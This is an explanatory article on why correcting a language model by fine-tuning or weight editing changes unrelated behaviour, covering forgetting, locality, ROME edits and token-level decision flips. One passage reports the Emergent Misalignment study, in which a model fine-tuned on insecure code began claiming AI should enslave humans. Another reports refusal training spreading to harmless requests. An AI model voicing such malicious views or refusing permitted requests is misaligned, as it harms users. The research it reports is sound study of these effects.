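# Correcting a pretrained language model without changing its other behaviour: why text generation is harder than classification

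## What does it mean to fix a language model and leave the rest of it unchanged?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, and the resulting models usually have faults, such as stating outdated facts, producing insults or inventing references. Training a new model from scratch costs far too much for most of these faults, so developers make a *correction*, which is any training or direct weight change that aims to alter one specific behaviour of an existing model. That behaviour is the *target behaviour*, and everything else the model does is *unrelated behaviour*. A correction should leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, but it often changes some of it too.

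An outdated answer is a simple example of a fault to correct. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026 (Knox, 2026, *Andy Burnham appointed Britain's new prime minister*). A model whose training text ends before that date will still name Starmer. The same fault recurs when the office changes hands again, and *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that Burnham is the country's seventh leader in ten years.

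### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the model returns the *next-token distribution*, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The prime minister of the UK is", an outdated model might give "Keir" a probability of 0.80, "Andy" 0.10, and all other tokens a combined 0.10. These figures are invented, as are those in the other small examples that follow.

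To generate a whole sentence, a program runs the model in a loop. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps: starting with a sequence, choosing the next token using the distribution, and appending it before repeating the process with the longer sequence. The generated text is the *continuation*. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token every time, so the model above always begins with "Keir". *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the model begins with "Keir" about eight times in ten and "Andy" about once in ten. With sampling, a model can therefore give different continuations of the same prompt even before it is corrected.

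The probabilities depend on the network's *weights*, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. *Fine-tuning* adjusts them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions, polite replies or a single corrected fact.

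A *classifier* is simpler. It returns one of a few labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, worked with a classifier that checks factual claims and a generator that writes answers to questions. They could find the classifier's most probable label by comparing all the labels, but for the generator they had to search among promising candidates, because the set of possible answers has no practical limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of twenty tokens. A classifier also makes only one choice per input, whereas a generator makes one per token, and each choice becomes part of the input to the next.

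### Catastrophic forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a neural network trains on something new. The idea goes back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment, in which they trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% by the tenth round, and to zero by the fifteenth. Even on 2+1 and 1+2, which were in both sets, the answers got much worse at first.

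The network forgot even though it had enough capacity for both the old and the new material. In a second experiment by McCloskey and Cohen, it readily learned two lists of paired items when it trained on them together, and lost the first list only when it trained on the second afterwards. People who learn two such lists in sequence also forget some of the first, but gradually.

Current work uses "catastrophic forgetting" for something milder. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), the term covers any case where fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts degrades the broader abilities a language model gained in pretraining. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found mostly low to moderate forgetting after common kinds of further training. The word "catastrophic" is therefore part of a name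 and doesn't indicate how severe the forgetting is. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the network has lost the underlying information. French recounts early cases in which a network appeared to have forgotten everything and then relearned it very quickly, although later work found deeper losses too. Harmon and colleagues similarly caution that when a language model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, it may only need a different prompt.

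### Four quantities

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary, and the natural logarithm gives units called nats. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39 nats. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible, as after "On Sunday we went to", and low after "The capital of France is".

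*Teacher forcing* means scoring a model token by token on a fixed reference text instead of letting it write its own. Suppose the reference answer is "Andy Burnham" and the outdated model gives "Andy" a probability of 0.10. The evaluator then supplies "Andy", and the model gives "Burnham" a probability of 0.90. The reference text scores 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, even though greedy decoding would have produced "Keir" first and the model would never have predicted a token after "Andy".

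*Perplexity* combines these scores into one figure for a whole text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p over the text's tokens. For the two tokens above, it is about 3.3, roughly what a model would score if it split its probability evenly among about three options at every step. Lower is better, and a model that gave every reference token probability 1 would score 1.

*KL divergence* measures how much two distributions differ, such as those of the original model, P, and the corrected model, Q, at the same point in the same text. It is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats. Swapping P and Q changes it to 0.37 nats.

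### Three demands on a correction

*Model editing* methods change a model's answer about one or a few facts by altering its weights. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) imagines a model from 2019 that still rated Theresa May a likelier answer than Boris Johnson to the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and it sets three requirements for any edit. *Reliability* means that the corrected model answers that question correctly, which now means naming Andy Burnham. *Generality* means that it also gives the new answer to rephrasings such as "Who is the UK PM?". *Locality* means that its answers to unrelated questions, such as "What sports team does Messi play for?", stay the same.

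These terms are still standard. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) defines them using the president of Mexico as the target and the capital of France as the unrelated question, and *ROSE* (2026) extends them to models that take images as well as text. De Cao and colleagues measure much the same things but call them success rate, equivalence accuracy and *retain accuracy*. Retain accuracy is the share of unrelated inputs on which the corrected model gives the same output as the original. They use "generality" differently, for whether an editing method works on a model that nobody prepared for editing.

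Reliability, generality and locality are each easy to achieve alone, but it is difficult to achieve all three with a single change to the weights. A model that replied "Andy Burnham" to every prompt would be perfectly reliable and general. An unedited model has perfect locality, which Jung and colleagues list as 1.0 in their results.

Locality compares the corrected model's output with the original model's output, even where the original was wrong. If the original model named Sydney as the capital of Australia, it must still do so after a correction to some other fact. De Cao and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that people may already have analysed and tested a working model's predictions at length, and that a change nobody asked for undoes that work even when the new answer is better.

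It can also be hard to decide which questions are unrelated to a correction. Burnham was until recently mayor of Greater Manchester, so a model that learns he is the new prime minister probably needs a new answer about the mayor too. But it should still answer "Who was prime minister in January 2026?" with Starmer. De Cao and colleagues' definition allows for this in principle, because it lets an answer change only if one of the revised facts influences it. Nobody can list every input that the revised facts don't influence, so developers use a *retention set*, a sample of prompts or texts on which they require the model to stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues drew their unrelated inputs at random, which will mostly produce questions like the one about Messi. It will rarely produce questions like the one about January 2026, where a clumsy correction seems much more likely to do harm.

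### Four meanings of "unchanged"

Researchers who have a retention set must still decide what counts as "the same" behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues measure locality by KL divergence, while Jung and colleagues, like *ROSE*, check whether the model returns the identical answer. Two other standards are also in common use.

The strictest meaning of "unchanged" is that the weights stay the same. Any correction to the weights violates this by definition, so some methods settle for keeping the new weights close to the old ones. De Cao and colleagues object that this guarantees little, because a tiny change in the weights can produce completely different outputs for many inputs. Identical weights don't guarantee identical answers from the product people use, either. For example, the system that Jung and colleagues built never alters the model, but it looks up new facts in an external store, adds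 them to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token.

The next criterion is *the same probabilities*, which requires the two models to return the same next-token distributions on every prompt in the retention set, so that the KL divergence is zero. This applies to everything the model might have written as well as to what it did write. Sampling can still produce different texts from the two models, but each text has the same probability under both.

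*The same chosen output* is a weaker requirement. Suppose the original model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and the corrected model gives it 0.60. Greedy decoding returns "Paris" both times, so retain accuracy does not change. With sampling, the share of replies that begin with some other token rises from 5% to 40%.

The weakest standard is *the same score on a benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers tend to rely on it when they announce new model versions. The following example shows how a correction could meet this standard on a benchmark of ten questions.

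| Questions | Original model | Corrected model | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | same right answer | none |
| 6 and 7 | right | wrong | −2 |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | right | +2 |
| 10 | wrong | a different wrong answer | none |

Both models score 70%, so the *drawdown*, the fall in accuracy (or the rise in perplexity) on unrelated data after a correction, is zero. However, retain accuracy is 50% because half of the answers have changed.

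If the prompts and the greedy decoding procedure stay fixed, each of these standards implies the weaker ones. The same weights give the same probabilities, which give the same outputs, which give the same score, but none of the reverse implications holds.

This happens with real models. The best counts come from *compression*, where engineers store a model's weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Compression poses the same problem as correction, because an altered model replaces the original. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed models with their originals on seven benchmark tasks. Accuracy moved by two percentage points at most, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call *flips*. The count leaves out cases like question 10, where one wrong answer replaces another. Singh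 (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, went through 1,707 published comparisons and found 145 in which the two models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of these, the models still differed in which questions they got right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. Singh warns that this case involved an older and rougher kind of compression and isn't typical. Across the 145 comparisons, the median share of questions that flipped was 7.2%.

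Dutta and colleagues distinguish between measures of *capability* and measures of *distance*. Capability measures, such as accuracy or perplexity, compare a model with the right answer or a reference text, so they can detect a loss of quality. Distance measures, such as flips or KL divergence, compare the model with the original, so they can detect a change. A correction may cause a loss of quality or a change without causing the other.

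Whether offsetting changes matter depends on what the questions are meant to test. Harmon and colleagues argue that they matter a great deal for factual knowledge, because recalling one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They also point out that raw counts can exaggerate forgetting. If two models guess at random on questions with two options, the first will be right and the second wrong on about a quarter of them, even though no knowledge has been lost. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the number of such changes expected from guessing alone.

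Which standard a model should meet depends on how it is used. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the example of software that stores a model's earlier outputs or tests a new version against them. Such software needs the same tokens, and a better answer disrupts it as much as a worse one. Identical tokens aren't enough when another program takes the model's probabilities as input, so De Cao and colleagues want the probabilities preserved too. Someone who only wants to know who the prime minister is needs the right name, whether or not the tokens and probabilities stay the same.

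## Why does correcting one behaviour change others?

A language model uses the same weights for many tasks. The weights that produce "Keir" after "The prime minister of the UK is" also help to continue recipes, poems and computer code. Changing them to correct one answer therefore changes, at least slightly, how the model computes many others. Most of these changes are too small to notice. The larger ones tend to affect prompts that the network processes in much the same way as the corrected one, and a short formula estimates their size.

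### The first-order rule

Fine-tuning usually works by *gradient descent*. For each training example, a program computes the *loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token the developer wants. The loss is large when p is small. The program then computes the *gradient*, which lists how quickly the loss would rise as each weight increased, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If gᵢ is the gradient for example i and η is the step size, the weights change by −ηgᵢ.

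The same step changes the loss on other examples too. For an example j with gradient gⱼ, the change is approximately

ΔLⱼ ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, the step size is 0.1 and the correction's gradient is (2, 1). An unrelated example with gradient (1, 1) gives a dot product of 3, so its loss falls by about 0.3. One with gradient (1, −3) gives −1, so its loss rises by about 0.1. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls such a fall *transfer* and such a rise *interference*. If the correction and the other example depend on entirely different weights, the dot product is zero and neither happens.

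A correction needs to transfer to rephrasings of the question. But the same overlap between gradients that makes this possible can also change answers that should stay the same, which is why generality and locality are hard to achieve together.

The rule is accurate only for small steps, and it covers only the probability of one reference token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version that covers the other prompt's whole next-token distribution. In this version, the log-probabilities change by roughly −η·A·K·G. G is the gap between the model's probabilities and the target on the trained prompt, K measures how similarly the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on its weights, and A converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log-probability.

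Lu and colleagues studied a common correction, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals as the answers. Two of the models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate also rose above 20% for harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". For part of the training, one model had about a 10% probability of refusing even ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms.

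K between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that resemble them was high throughout training. This is only a correlation, and Lu and colleagues measured K only for the first token of the reply. But they also trained models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently before teaching them to refuse. Those models refused fewer harmless requests, which is better evidence that the overlap causes refusal to spread to harmless prompts.

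### A rank-one edit, worked through

Some model editing methods compute the weight change directly with a formula. The best known is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a single matrix W in one layer of the network. The layer receives a vector k, called the *key*, which represents the prompt at that point, and it returns Wk. To edit a fact, ROME chooses a new output v for that fact's key, kₑ, and adds a matrix Δ to W. In a simplified form,

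Δ = (v − Wkₑ) kₑᵀ / (kₑᵀkₑ)

For the edited prompt, Δkₑ equals v − Wkₑ, which is the shift that the edit requires. For any other key k′, the layer's output moves by the same shift multiplied by (kₑ·k′)/(kₑ·kₑ). If the two keys are equally long, this fraction is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, if the edit moves the output for its own prompt by (5, −2), the output for an unrelated prompt whose key has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with kₑ moves by 10% of that, or (0.5, −0.2).

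Only a key perpendicular to a weight change is completely unaffected by it. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) bases a training method on this, confining weight changes to directions perpendicular to the network's representations of old data.

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) gives the full ROME formula, which also accounts for the directions keys usually point in. It gives less weight to directions that many ordinary prompts share, so the average disturbance is smaller than in the simplified version, but not zero.

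### Many edits to the same model

These small shifts add up. Suppose a developer makes 100 edits of equal size, and each also moves the same unrelated prompt 10% as far as it moves its own target. If the shifts to that prompt all point the same way, it moves ten times as far as one edit moves its target. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the prompt moves about as far as one edit moves its target (√100 × 0.1 = 1).

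Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They used ROME to insert up to 1,000 false facts one after another. At first, new edits succeeded almost every time, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, related facts about other subjects, and some of its skill at tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, it suddenly lost nearly everything, including the ability to take in further edits. With MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers, the sudden loss came after about 1,400 edits. The proposed explanation is that the edited layer drifts so far from its original state that the rest of the network can no longer use its output.

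With ROME, the sudden collapse came mostly from a programming error. Some single edits could ruin the model even when they came first, and these moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues found that the published code mixed two versions of the key, one from the bare prompt and one averaged over several contexts. When the keys don't match, the denominator of the update formula can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. With consistent keys, GPT-J went through 5,000 edits without a sudden collapse.

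The gradual damage remained. In tests on related facts about other subjects, the model ranked the original answer above the newly inserted one 81% of the time when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, but 60% of the time after 5,000 edits to the same copy. The error also doesn't explain MEMIT's collapse, because the edit that triggered it did no such harm when it came first.

Later methods allow far more edits. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) showed that repeated editing makes the numbers in the edited matrix disproportionately large, so its layer contributes too much to the model's output. They limited this growth and stopped optimising each edit earlier, which let them make 10,000 edits without reducing performance on the other tasks they tested.

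*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that keep a running average of the gradients from all edits so far, subtract it from each new gradient and rescale the result. The subtraction removes the part that all edits have in common, which would otherwise push the weights in the same direction with each edit. Successive updates are then nearly perpendicular, so their side effects mostly don't reinforce one another. On Llama 3 8B, three such methods largely preserved performance on five language-understanding tasks through 30,000 edits, while older methods declined quickly. The longest sequence in the study had 2 million edits.

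Unrelated behaviour still changed, though. After 500,000 edits with Ma and colleagues' method, the accuracy of another model, Mistral 7B, on supposedly unrelated facts had risen from 41.6% to 56.5%.

### Models with little room left

A network of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight. To see what happens near the limit, they pretrained models with 6 million weights on different amounts of text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text similar to the pretraining data. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. When the penalty was strong, the smallest and longest-trained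 models never reached the target level of Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data.

These models are tiny, and bigger ones forgot less. But they were trained on a realistic number of tokens per weight. Marek and colleagues note that some models meant for cheap everyday use are trained on up to 60,000.

Limited capacity can't be the main reason that correcting one fact changes other behaviour. At 2 to 4 bits per weight, even a model with 6 million weights can store at least 12 million bits, and the name of a new prime minister needs very few of them. Capacity matters more when a developer adds a whole language or a large body of facts. In another experiment by Marek and colleagues, a model with 2 million weights learned four simple number tasks one after another and completely lost the earlier ones. It kept all four when its training also included examples of the old tasks that it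 had generated itself, so it had enough capacity for all of them.

Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The snapshot pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was initially better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but it was more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions.

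Springer and colleagues then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more its perplexity rose. Noise contains nothing to learn, so competition for space between new and old material can't explain this. Longer pretraining apparently makes any change to the weights more harmful. In OLMo models with 7 billion weights, however, they didn't find that pretraining on more tokens, up to 3 trillion, led to worse fine-tuned models. They leave open whether it would with even longer pretraining.

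### Training against a confident answer

How much a model forgets also depends on the content of the training examples. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the forgetting to *confident conflicts*. These are tokens in the training text that the model gives a low probability when its entropy is also low, meaning that it strongly favours another token. In their example, a model that would call an object a "ball" is trained to call it a "truncated icosahedron".

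The arithmetic shows why such tokens could do damage. At each token, the training signal entering the network is the vector of the model's probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the wanted token and 0 for all others. The table gives this vector's length for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Model's probabilities | Token to learn | Entropy (nats) | Strength of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | the favourite | 0.17 | 0.03 |
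| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | any | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | one of the others | 0.17 | 1.39 |

To test the idea, Diao and colleagues fine-tuned a model while ignoring every token in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the forgetting on their general benchmarks.

A cruder filter, which ignored the 15% of tokens ranked lowest by entropy alone, also prevented forgetting but lowered the mathematics score to 65.6, from 68.3 before fine-tuning. The final method keeps all the tokens but gives more weight to those with higher entropy. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average on general benchmarks by 4.6 points, while the weighted version lowered it by 1.0 and achieved almost the same mathematics score.

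*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that *high*-entropy tokens dominate training and pull the model away from its original state. Its calculation compares uncertain tokens (the table's second row) with ones where the model is confident and right (the first row), while Diao and colleagues are concerned with the third row. Both comparisons are correct, despite the apparent contradiction. Which kind of token does more harm overall also depends on how common each is in the training text.

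Confident conflicts are rare in some training text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. Even with a looser cutoff of 25%, an average of only 0.36 of the thousands of tokens in each batch counted as confident conflicts. Yet ordinary fine-tuning on these sentences lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks from 66.8 to 55.8. So confident conflicts can't be the only cause of forgetting, and they may not be the main cause outside the kinds of data that Diao and colleagues used.

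But they are hard to avoid when correcting a model. A model that confidently names Starmer as prime minister has to learn "Andy" where it strongly expects "Keir", and a filter that ignored this token would prevent the correction. Diao and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit correcting outdated facts, because it would protect the old answer.

### How changes spread in generated text

An early example comes from attempts to stop models producing insults and slurs. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied several methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". That method steers the network during generation without changing its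 weights, so it isn't strictly a correction. But the disproportionate rise also appeared with ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, which does change the weights. Part of the overall rise probably came from training on comments from elsewhere and testing on tweets.

The generated text also got worse. When Xu and colleagues asked people to compare continuations, the detoxified models' continuations were more likely to go off topic if the prompt was in African-American English. This was largely because of the training data. Annotators often mistake African-American English for toxic language, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so the models learned to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities as well as insults. A method with perfect locality would not have prevented this, because the training data itself linked the dialect and these groups with toxicity.

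In the translation experiment, fine-tuning made the model's translations slightly better but made it worse at following instructions about how to translate. Before fine-tuning, it could follow instructions to translate formally, change the grammatical gender or make the translation shorter. Afterwards, its average score on such instructions fell from 71.1 to 32.3. When asked for a formal translation of "with you", for example, the fine-tuned model wrote the informal "contigo" instead of "con usted".

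A method that holds important weights near their original values kept the general benchmark average at 65.1, but the score on translation instructions still fell to 35.3. Scholz and colleagues suggest that following these instructions depends on weights that translation training keeps changing. Their explanation fits the first-order rule, but they didn't measure changes in individual weights.

Fine-tuning can also affect prompts that look nothing like the training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the model's answers were then malicious or otherwise alarming, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers weren't trying to remove a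 fault, but their result matters for corrections because it shows that similar wording or subject matter is a poor guide to where a change will appear. The intent that the examples implied also made a difference. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it without becoming malicious elsewhere.

### Lost knowledge or a lost format?

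The quick relearning that French described in early networks also occurs in language models. In an experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. After the researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass on half of the old data, accuracy also recovered on the other half. The model had not seen those answers again, so it must have kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to produce it when asked.

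*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes such losses of ability to the first few tokens of the answer, which largely determine the rest. If training on a new task changes how answers begin, the model can fail on questions whose answers it still stores. Repairing this often takes only 50 to 100 examples, whereas restoring knowledge the model has actually lost takes extensive retraining.

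Both kinds of loss can occur in the same model. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 for ten passes through a set of instructions and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy briefly on ordinary web text to restore its pretraining style of writing. Early copies matched or exceeded the original model's scores on two knowledge tests. Later copies improved but stayed clearly below the original. The web text might have retaught some of the facts, although Zhang and colleagues made this less likely by choosing passages that the original model already predicted well. Any reteaching would overstate the recovery, so the later copies' shortfall is good evidence that they had lost some knowledge.

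*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score doesn't show which of the two kinds of loss has occurred. A developer can find out by briefly retraining a copy of the model on some of the old examples and testing it on the rest. In either case, users get the wrong answer until someone repairs the model.

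## Why can a classifier absorb a shift that changes generated text?

A correction causes small shifts in probability on unrelated inputs. These shifts can leave almost all of a classifier's labels unchanged but still change most of the text a generator writes, because the two models differ in how many choices they make and how close the options are in probability.

### A single choice

Suppose a spam filter gives a message a 0.90 probability of being spam, and a correction to some other behaviour lowers that probability to 0.70. The filter still labels the message "spam", because the label changes only when the probability falls below 0.50, the *decision boundary*.

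A generator that uses greedy decoding also has a boundary, where a different token becomes the most probable. After "On Sunday we went to the", a model might give "park" a probability of 0.21 and "beach" 0.20, with the rest spread over hundreds of other words. If "park" loses 0.01 and "beach" gains 0.01, the model writes "beach" instead.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* proves that the top choice can change only if the *total variation* is at least half the gap between the two leading probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. The spam filter's gap is 0.80, so the label can't change unless the total variation reaches 0.40, and the fall from 0.90 to 0.70 is a total variation of only 0.20. The gap between "park" and "beach" is 0.01, so a total variation just above 0.005 can change the top choice.

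The number of changed choices therefore depends on how many of them were close to a tie, as well as on the size of the shift. For small random shifts, the same paper derives an estimate:

share of choices that change ≈ ½ × d × s

Here the gap is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two leading tokens, s is how far the shift moves that gap on average, and d is the density of gaps near zero. The factor of ½ is included because half of the shifts widen the gap instead of closing it. For example, if 1% of tokens have a gap below 0.1 nats, meaning that the leading token is at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up, then d is 0.1 per nat. A correction that moves the gaps by 0.1 nats on average would then change about ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the tokens. For compressed models, the estimate was typically within 9% of the measured rate on each of five kinds of text. Nobody has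 checked it on fine-tuned models, where a correction may push many gaps in the same direction, and the factor of ½ would then be wrong.

The same argument applies to labels and tokens. A small shift can change the label from a classifier that gives "spam" a probability of 0.51 as easily as it can change the choice between "park" and "beach". A generator completing "The capital of France is" is as safe from such a shift as a confident classifier. But a classifier makes one choice per input, while a page of text requires hundreds, and at least a few of them are likely to be near ties.

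### Hundreds of choices in a row

If each token independently has a probability q of changing, the chance that at least one of n tokens changes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.5%, a single label changes 0.5% of the time. A 20-token answer changes about 10% of the time, a 200-token answer about 63%, and a 1,000-token answer more than 99%.

Real changes aren't independent, because some texts contain far more near ties than others. Suppose 20% of prompts are open-ended and each token in their outputs has a 2.5% chance of changing, while the outputs for all other prompts never change. The average rate is still 0.5%, but only about 20% of the 200-token texts now differ. In principle, the same average could come from 0.5% of the texts changing at every token, from all of them changing at one token each, or from anything in between.

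*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* also tested the independence assumption. In 43 pairs of models, one model proposed tokens and the other accepted those it would have chosen itself. Disagreements cluster, so a formula that treated them as independent overestimated the acceptance rate for every pair, by a little over two percentage points on average. The 63% is therefore only a rough estimate.

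The calculation also stops at the first changed token. After that token, the two models are continuing different texts, so their later choices can differ even where the correction had no direct effect. If "beach" replaces "park", the next sentence is more likely to mention sand than swings.

Rounding differences alone can change generated text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with greedy decoding in two 16-bit number formats that round slightly differently, and changed nothing else. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and benchmark.

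Du and colleagues then looked for the cause in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Its output differed between the formats on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. Rounding errors had built up inside the network to a similar extent whether or not the output changed, but the gap between the raw scores of the two leading tokens differed greatly. The median gap was about 0.00001 where the outputs diverged, and the two tokens tied exactly in 30 of those 59 cases. In matched cases where the outputs stayed the same, the median gap was 5.9. After diverging, 24 of the 59 pairs ended at different lengths, in one case by 236 tokens.

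They also tried a repair, recomputing the final scores with 32-bit numbers when the gap was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of tokens. On one type of chip, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points in the models it helped, but some models didn't benefit at all. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of gaps because it shows that intervening only at the near ties can prevent many of the changes.

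Longer outputs give such ties more chances to occur. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a model with 7 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before answering mathematics problems. Over 90% of the model's outputs differed between configurations that should have been equivalent when it used one of the 16-bit formats, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

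### Reducing a text to a label

Two different texts often contain the same answer, and identical texts always do. Agreement on answers is therefore never lower than agreement on wording, and it is often much higher. When Du and colleagues gave programming tasks to Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, it wrote identical code in both number formats for 26.2% of the tasks, but the two versions either both passed the tests or both failed for 97.6%.

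*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference by asking five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, with settings that should have produced the same output every time. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o didn't produce ten identical texts for any question, but it chose the same option all ten times for 95.2% of the questions.

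The answer isn't always so stable. When it depends on a long calculation, a changed token early on can change the result as well as the wording. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions. Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs varied more between runs, in both wording and answers. In Du and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-3B, the change of number format turned a right final answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19% of the mathematics problems.

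### Fact-checking and question answering in 2021

De Cao and colleagues used BERT as a classifier to label claims such as "Nepal borders France" as true or false, and BART as a generator to answer questions such as "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?". Both models are tiny by current standards, with fewer than 140 million weights each.

Each correction reversed one of BERT's labels or replaced one of BART's answers with another that was plausible under BART. The simplest method fine-tuned the model on that one example until its output changed, for up to 100 steps. Retain accuracy was then measured on other inputs.

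| Method | Retain accuracy, fact-checking | Retain accuracy, question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 86.95% | 67.55% |
| Fine-tuning the first layer only | 99.44% | 91.43% |
| Fine-tuning all layers, with a cap on each weight's change | 94.07% | 95.56% |
| KnowledgeEditor, their own method | 98.14% | 98.73% |
| KnowledgeEditor, limiting only the distance between old and new weights | 45.10% | 46.66% |

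Fine-tuning all layers made every correction succeed on both tasks, but it also changed 13% of the labels for other claims and 32% of the answers to other questions. Benchmark performance fell by only 2.25% of its original level in fact-checking and 4.50% in question answering. With only two labels, every change turns a right label wrong or a wrong one right. If the two measurements cover the same claims, at least 5.4% of all labels must therefore have gone from wrong to right. In question answering, an answer can also change from one wrong text to another, which doesn't affect the score.

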